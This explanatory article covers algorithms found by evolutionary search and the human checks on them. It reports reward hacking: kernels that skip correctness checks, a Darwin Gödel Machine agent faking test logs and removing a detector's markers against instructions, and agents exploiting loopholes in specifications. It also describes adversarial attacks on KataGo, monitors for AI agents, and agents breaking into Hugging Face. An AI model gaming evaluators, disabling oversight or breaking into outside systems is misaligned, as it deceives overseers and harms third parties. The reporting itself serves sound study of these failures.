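The second family, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing population of strategies for each player. Each round, it plays them against one another, chooses a mixture of them as the opponent, and adds the strategy that does best against it. Choosing the mixture is the same problem as choosing opponents in AlphaStar's league. AlphaEvolve evolved one rule for choosing the mixture during training and another for choosing the final mixture that the evaluator scores.

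The resulting algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, blends two ways of choosing:

$$\sigma = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_{\text{regret}} + \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{best}}$$

The first part comes from a version of regret matching, and the second favours the strategies with the highest current payoffs. During training, $\lambda$ falls from 0.3 to 0.05 over the first 75 rounds. Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SHOR-PSRO, and the table gives the results, with their logarithmic scores converted into factors.

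| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove regret matching | 196 times worse | 19 times worse |
| Remove the part that favours the best payers | 1.2 times worse | 1.05 times better |
| Keep $\lambda$ and related settings fixed | 1.3 times worse | 1.04 times better |
| Use the final-mixture rule in training too | 3.8 times worse | 3.5 times worse |
| Use the training rule for the final mixture too | 1.7 times better | 1.05 times better |
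| Replace everything with a short program, PM-PSRO | 1.1 times worse | 1.15 times better |

Regret matching, which people invented, accounts for most of the algorithm's performance. The blend and its falling $\lambda$, which the paper's abstract presents as the main innovations, helped a little on the training games and not at all on the others. The separate rule for the final mixture didn't improve results on either set.

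Still, the search found rules that work outside the contest they won. The researchers generated 1,000 random games for each of several sizes, with three to five players and 20 to 100 actions each. SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO both reached lower exploitability than four established human-designed rules. These games are unrelated to poker or dice, so this is much stronger evidence than a win at Goofspiel with one more card. The advantage doesn't extend to two-player games of this kind, where an existing exact method beats all of these rules. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their results rest on a single evolutionary run.

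### Lion, an evolved optimiser

Google published Lion in 2023, so other teams have had several years to test it. Lion is an optimiser, or learning rule, and its main rival is AdamW. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the evolutionary search that produced Lion. The search started from AdamW and removed the oldest program at each step, as Google's 2018 image-classifier search had done. Random search through more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW. Evolution beat AdamW even when the researchers used four times as much computation to tune AdamW's constants.

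In Lion, $g$ is the slope of the error with respect to a weight $w$, and $m$ is a running average of past slopes. The rule is

$$u = \operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the weights shrink. If the blend of $m$ and $g$ is 0.003 for one weight and 20 for another, $u$ is 1 for both, and apart from the shrinkage both weights fall by the same amount. AdamW divides each step by a second running average, which records how large the slopes usually are. Lion doesn't need that average, so it takes less memory.

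The search produced a messier program that included an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. Chen and colleagues cut it down by hand to the few lines above.

The researchers also checked for overfitting, because each candidate trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. They tested programs on a task about 500 times larger than the one used in the search. Typically, the score on the larger task began to fall at some point in a run while the search score kept rising. This happened 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another, and the runs where it happened later tended to find better optimisers. The researchers therefore used a series of larger tasks to choose the final program.

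Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reduced the computation needed to pretrain image classifiers by up to five times, and to train image generators by up to 2.3 times. On language models, its performance was similar to or better than Adam's. They said that its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets, and that it shrank when each training step used few examples. Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

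Lion did less well in later comparisons on language models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each of eleven optimisers separately. Lion ranged from slightly faster than AdamW to 5% slower, and it fell further behind as models grew. The largest model they tested Lion on had 520 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model.

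Wen and colleagues also explain why so many new optimisers look good at first. They took a widely copied recipe for AdamW, changed only the learning rate, and made training up to twice as fast. A new optimiser that is twice as fast as AdamW on the old recipe may be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate. Copying AdamW's settings can also make a new optimiser look worse than it is. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so a test that gives both the same value is unfair to one of them.

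In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models and found that Lion did poorly when each step used little text and much better when it used more. Chen and colleagues had reported the same pattern. With little text the slopes are noisy, and since Lion uses only the sign, a small error near zero reverses the whole step.

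The two 2025 studies reach different conclusions about the best optimiser. Semenov and colleagues rank AdEMAMix and MARS first on their largest standard models, while Wen and colleagues favour a group that includes Muon and Soap. All four are human designs. Lion has not displaced its human-designed rivals in training language models, where the contest is now mainly between AdamW and Muon. Lion still did better than most evolved programs, since it works on tasks far larger than those used to select it. The re-tests also do not settle Chen and colleagues' largest claims, which were about image models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, praises Lion for being short and readable but warns that optimisers discovered on small tasks need especially careful validation.

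### Winning by exploiting the evaluator

The extra parts of VAD-CFR lowered exploitability on the games used to select them. This differs from reward hacking, where a program scores well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, so its win isn't real even in the original contest.

Researchers have known for decades that evolved programs can win by exploiting flaws in a test. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many others collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a system that repairs software had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. The evolved program passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, programs played a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and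 crashed.

In a third example, Charles Ofria wanted to remove self-copying digital organisms that had mutated to copy themselves faster than their parents, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The mutants that survived had code that didn't copy itself when it received the test's inputs, but still copied itself quickly in the main environment.

Language models have made evolutionary search more capable, but its winners can still fail outside the contest they won. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for graphics processors. The company claimed that the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. Outside users soon found that some kernels were not that fast, and that one with a claimed 150-fold gain was about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged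 that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. It withdrew the claims and promised to revise the paper.

A kernel that skips its calculation is nearly always faster than one that does it, so a search for speed strongly favours any way around the check. The search is also more likely to find one if it makes more attempts. If one edit in a thousand happens to exploit a flaw in the check, the chance that at least one of 2,000 attempts does so is $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%.

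Researchers at Sakana AI and elsewhere developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. They report that its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. They also found that one agent had written a fake log of passing tests that it had never run. The agent then read the log as real and treated its changes as correct.

That could have been an ordinary language-model error rather than an attempt to score well. The follow-up was a clearer case of reward hacking. The researchers asked the system to reduce such fabrications and scored it with a detector that relied on markers in the agent's logs. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been told not to. The researchers discovered this because they kept each version's code and could see what had changed.

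### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

A winner may also fail outside its contest even when the evaluator scored it accurately. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human under normal conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97% of its games.

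The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which itself beats amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The attacker could consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves, which most opponents can't do, but human experts have learned this strategy and won with it unaided.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start well under 1% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computation as the defence, and it won 92% of games. A new attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for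 no reason.

In the second defence, an arms race, the researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the next attacker won 42% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo searched to a moderate depth but only 4% when it searched eight times as deep, so the defence did make attacks harder. In the terms of the predator and prey experiments, KataGo had made much more historical than global progress.

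The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which might have judged rings better. A retrained attacker still won 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore certain kinds of position. They have ruled out the convolutional network as the explanation, but they haven't directly shown that self-play is the cause.

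The most recent KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, after the developer had added examples of two newer attacks to its training. An attacker won 56% of games against it even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. That is about a thousand times the 64 steps that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. A newer network might do better, but someone would have to train new attackers against it to show that it was robust, because wins against the old ones would be weak evidence.

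Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go. Such an attack gives only a lower limit, because a stronger attack may always turn up. Finding attacks also takes a lot of computation, 18 times as much as training the defences in the arms race. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less computation, or using methods such as PSRO that train against a varied population. The evolved PSRO variants have so far been shown to work only in games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly.

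### Checks on a claimed win

The most obvious check is to test the winner on held-out tasks, but a task no longer counts as held out once it has been used to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues chose Lion with the help of larger tasks, so only other tasks could then show how well it generalised. For programs that compete, the held-out set should include opponents trained specifically to beat the winner.

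The winner of a contest can depend on whether the algorithms get equal data or equal training time, so an evolved algorithm that wins under one budget may lose under the other. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, on small language and image models. With equal amounts of data, Muon won all 20 paired comparisons on the final test. With equal training time, Muon led on images but AdamW led on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Muon also suffered more from poor tuning. With one configuration picked at random from each optimiser's pool, Muon fell about 14% short on the study's measure of training performance and AdamW about 8%.

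The result of a contest also depends on when performance is measured. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, AdamW overtakes Muon when models are compared after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to particular tasks. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports better average results for Muon in five of six fine-tuning comparisons on existing models. If researchers can't yet agree on which of two well-studied human designs is better, they should be slow to accept a small lead for a new evolved one.

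Running VAD-CFR again would give the same numbers, because exploitability in small games is an exact calculation. The evolutionary search might produce a quite different algorithm each time, so only repeating the search would show how dependably AlphaEvolve finds good ones.

Removing components is often the easiest check, as long as researchers score the result on held-out tasks. If they had tested only on the training games, the parts of SHOR-PSRO that did nothing elsewhere would have looked useful. Removing components can also expose a faulty evaluator. If someone deletes the main calculation from a kernel and the evaluator still accepts its answers, the evaluator isn't checking them.

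## What people still decide and check when machines design algorithms

Someone has to decide to run each of these checks. Control over algorithm design involves at least six decisions, and even when a machine writes nearly every line of an algorithm, people may still choose the problem, the score and the version that goes into use.

| Decision | AlphaEvolve | DiscoRL | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
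| Goal | user | researchers | researchers |
| Evaluator | user writes and runs it | scores in games that people made | programming benchmarks that people chose |
| Search space | user marks the code that may change | researchers choose the form of the rule, training sets its weights | the agents' own code |
| Budget | user | researchers | researchers |
| Which winner to use | user | researchers | researchers |
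| Whether the search may alter itself | only the wording of its prompts | no, a fixed procedure adjusts the rule | agents rewrite the code that writes later versions |

People choose the goal, evaluator, budget and winner in all three systems. The machines have more influence over what the search can find, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine they also change part of the search process.

According to InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve Enters Google Cloud as an Agentic System for Algorithm Optimization* (2025), AlphaEvolve's users prepare a problem specification, an evaluation function and a starting program that already does the task, even if slowly. In a tutorial from Google, the search runs through a script on the user's computer, so the user can end the search by stopping the script.

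Google's system relies on the scores it receives, so users have to find any mistakes in the evaluator themselves. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to give every wrong or infeasible candidate a failure score, however fast or cheap it is, and calls this the main defence against gaming. This works only if the evaluator detects wrong answers, and Sakana AI's evaluator for graphics kernels sometimes missed them.

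Even with a good evaluator, people have to choose between competing goals. A user who wants a program to be both fast and accurate can require 99% accuracy and search for the fastest program, then repeat the search at 98% and 97%. This gives the best speed at each level, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more speed.

It is less clear who defines the search space. For the matrix multiplication problem, Google DeepMind (2025) gave AlphaEvolve a minimal skeleton of a program. In 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the program's optimiser, its starting weights and its loss function, which is the quantity the program is designed to reduce as it runs. AlphaEvolve therefore redesigned an internal measure of success, but people still judged each version by how few multiplications it achieved.

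People can keep control of the evaluator only if the candidates can't alter it, and this is harder to ensure when a search can alter itself. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled part of its evaluator by removing the markers that a detector relied on. It did this by changing its own code, which the researchers had allowed.

### Ways of checking a machine-made algorithm

Reading the code is the oldest way to check an algorithm, and it sometimes reveals problems that tests miss. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve evolved for Google's data centres divides by the share of a machine's free memory that a job would take. A reader can see that a job that needs no memory would cause a division by zero, so the scheduler would need to handle it separately. Replaying past workloads would reveal the problem only if they included such a job. But reading the formula couldn't show how much computing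 capacity it would save, so Google had to measure that.

DiscoRL's learning rule is a neural network, so people can't read it line by line. Researchers have found patterns in its predictions, but these are far from fully explaining the rule. People have to run the rule in an unusual situation to find out what it does there.

Readable code also lets people improve on what the machine made. Li and colleagues could simplify VAD-CFR into WOP-CFR because they could see its separate parts, and Chen and colleagues did the same with Lion. A learned network is harder to simplify. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* simplified one, but it was only a single learned function, whereas DiscoRL learned a whole rule.

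Removing parts of a program shows which ones contribute to the score, but it can mislead when two parts do the same job. If two safeguards catch the same error, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would break the program.

Testing can cover the whole program without anyone understanding it, but can miss rare failures. A program that fails on one input in a million has about a 90% chance of passing 100,000 random tests. A faulty program is even more likely to get past the tests if the search has had thousands of attempts at finding programs that pass.

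A laboratory can also have one AI check another's work. In Google DeepMind's mathematics system Aletheia, one component proposes a solution, another looks for errors, and a third makes revisions. In a December 2025 trial reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, researchers ran Aletheia on 700 open problems and found only 6.5% of its answers useful. Newer models would probably do better, but the trial shows that many poor answers can get past a checker that reasons in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest of the urgent questions facing policymakers and science funders.

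A formal proof can cover every possible input. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. The weak point is the theorem, because people have to translate what they want into Lean, and a valid proof of the wrong theorem doesn't show that the algorithm does what they wanted. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), which presents a framework for checking machine-made quantum algorithms, cites a related argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that when an AI translates a proof from ordinary language into Lean, a successful check does not guarantee that the original was correct.

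### Quantum programs that nobody can run yet

Quantum computing is a natural place to try formal proof, because existing quantum computers are too small to run the most interesting programs, and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted ones. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, had teams of agents write new quantum programs and prove in Lean that the programs worked. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 models.

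Researchers began each problem by writing a specification with placeholders for the agents to fill in. One problem concerned fusion, in which fast alpha particles must give enough energy back to the hydrogen fuel to keep the reaction going. Its specification required a program that simulates one alpha particle among 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons, to within a stated error. The agents had to supply the circuit (the sequence of quantum operations), the number of extra working qubits, the amount of computation they claimed the circuit needed, and proofs that it was correct and needed no more than that amount.

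The proofs of correctness work backwards from the result. If an ordinary program ends by doubling a number $x$, and the result must be at least 10, then $x$ must be at least 5 before the doubling. If an earlier line adds 2 to $x$, then $x$ must be at least 3 before that line, and so on back to the start. Quantum programs need a more complicated version, in which a state can satisfy a condition to any degree between 0 and 1.

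Agents could have cheated by weakening the theorem, changing a definition or adding a convenient assumption. A separate verifier therefore checked every submission in a clean environment. It compared the theorems and definitions with a frozen copy of the specification and allowed only Lean's standard axioms.

The best verified program for each problem went into a shared wiki, where new teams could start from it. To replace it, a later program normally had to use at least 5% less computation. Like code evolution, the procedure had inheritance and selection against a fixed test, but it had no single rule for choosing parents, and each researcher organised a team of agents differently. Every four hours, the teams met in a virtual conference to criticise one another's ideas. Across the three scientific simulations, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute 61% of the gains to ideas from within a team,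 24% to conferences and 15% to the wiki, though they say credit is often hard to separate.

#### The savings

For four of the five problems, cost means the number of error-corrected qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are operations that require many resources on error-corrected machines.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a common arithmetic routine | over $1.08 \times 10^8$ | $3.70 \times 10^5$ | over 290 times |
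| Alpha particle in fusion fuel | $5.42 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.59 \times 10^{14}$ | 11.8 times |
| Light-sensitive molecule | $4.98 \times 10^{15}$ | $6.06 \times 10^{14}$ | 8.22 times |
| Cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down medicines | $1.09 \times 10^{12}$ | $4.37 \times 10^{11}$ | 2.49 times |

The fifth problem was searching an unsorted list with several queries at once. The agents cut the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57 for finding every target and up to 1.22 for finding any one target.

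Formal proof contributed least to the largest improvement, a 290-fold reduction in the cost of computing arcsine. The agents first used only a restricted set of gates, so that an ordinary computer could test the circuit in seconds. This reduced the cost to $4.15 \times 10^5$, 260 times below the baseline. They then dropped the restriction and relied on proof, which saved another 11%. The baseline comes from a 2018 paper, so the 290-fold reduction includes any gains a determined human team could have made since then.

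The fusion result is a better example of what proof makes possible. The new program takes 12.8 times fewer steps than the baseline, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates, and it uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Multiplying these factors gives

$$\frac{12.8}{1.42} \times \frac{5650}{4338} \approx 11.7$$

which matches the reported 11.8 apart from rounding. Most of the saving comes from a physical law. The number of steps depends on the strongest interaction the program has to allow for, and the baseline allowed for arrangements of electrons that can't exist in nature. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a grid of positions, where at most two can share a point, so impossible crowds no longer add to the number of steps.

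The agents could use this law because the specification required the right answer only for physically possible electron states. For the light-sensitive molecule, the researchers required the right answer for all states, including impossible ones, to match the baseline, which ruled out improvements of this kind. Shirobokov and colleagues cite this as an example of how a specification can limit the savings, because agents "cannot optimize beyond" it.

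The researchers also made some of the baselines harder to beat. The best published cost for cytochrome P450 was $2.26 \times 10^{12}$, and they roughly halved it by adding recent improvements from other papers before comparing it with the agents' program. The program improved on this stronger baseline by a factor of 2.49, but the factor would have been about five against the published figure.

#### What the proofs leave open

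Lean verified that each program meets its specification with the stated resource use. It did not verify that the specification describes real fusion fuel, or that qubits multiplied by T gates is the right measure for a future machine. The savings also depend on the baselines, and for the fusion problem the researchers calculated the baseline from a formula in an earlier paper.

The agents also found loopholes in the specifications. In one case they exploited the way the specification counted a type of gate, which improved the official score without improving the circuit. The researchers closed such loopholes by revising the specifications. Reward hacking was therefore still possible under formal proof, but it was confined to the specifications, a few pages that people had written and could reread.

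People can test a specification by checking whether it rejects something known to be wrong. In another project from November 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says the researchers also tried older versions with known flaws. The system identified the flaws and could not complete the proof while they were present. This is good evidence that the specification rules out those flaws, but weaker evidence that it rules out flaws nobody has found yet.

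Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the quantum figures come from Google itself and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. However, Google has published the specifications and proofs, so anyone with Lean can recheck the resources the new programs need, whereas outsiders can't recheck the data-centre savings. The fusion simulation would probably be too large to run on early error-corrected machines, because it needs about 100 billion T gates for each of its 500 runs and researchers expect those machines to manage roughly a million operations.

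People chose the problems, put their expertise into the specifications, and gave the agents only general instructions to reduce the cost. They did not suggest solutions during the search. According to Infobae, the researchers credit the results to their knowledge of quantum algorithms and their design of the agent teams. That is plausible, but the project did not include less expert users for comparison.

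### How much of their own research the laboratories have automated

AI companies describe a similar division of labour in their own research, where agents write code, run experiments and fix faults under supervision. Most of this work involves no population of candidates and no selection, so the companies' figures on this work are poor evidence about evolutionary search, but they are relevant to how much of the design work people still do.

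In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the areas Anthropic measured were at AL5.

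The company based these numbers on internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check them. They also don't directly measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time, and Claude now does it instantly. Research would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast, because the other 74% would still take as long as before. To double the pace, Claude would have to save half of the researchers' time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the bottleneck at Anthropic has moved to people reviewing the code.

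People also can't review most of what the agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. At this scale, people oversee the agents mostly by designing the monitors and looking at the cases they pass on.

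OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. This figure counts time spent on failed experiments the same as time spent on successful ones. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

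OpenAI reports that over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents also wrote very little about high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. AlphaEvolve leaves similar decisions to its users. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than these measures of activity suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

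### Proposals to slow automated research

Anthropic wants a way to slow development if AI systems begin to build their successors with little human help. In June, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to go public. Anthropic's own wording, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, was milder. The company thought it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research could keep up.

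More people in the industry called for a slowdown in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and supported mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) describes the responses. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia thought companies could pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said they should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

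Independent evaluation is the best-supported part of these proposals, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows why outside scrutiny is useful. The non-profit, which tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's February claim that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

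A slowdown is harder to arrange. By Hendrycks's argument, competition penalises a company that slows down alone, and Scientific American notes that the scale of computing involved makes a slowdown hard to monitor or enforce. A rule that covers one class of model may also redirect research without slowing it much. In July, after discovering that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

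Pausing the training of new models wouldn't stop code evolution, which can run on existing models. But it would hold the method back indirectly, since better language models make AlphaEvolve's searches more productive.

The leading companies were still releasing new models in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model behind the quantum work, on a widely cited index. OpenAI built a new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, then limited it to approved customers after the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.
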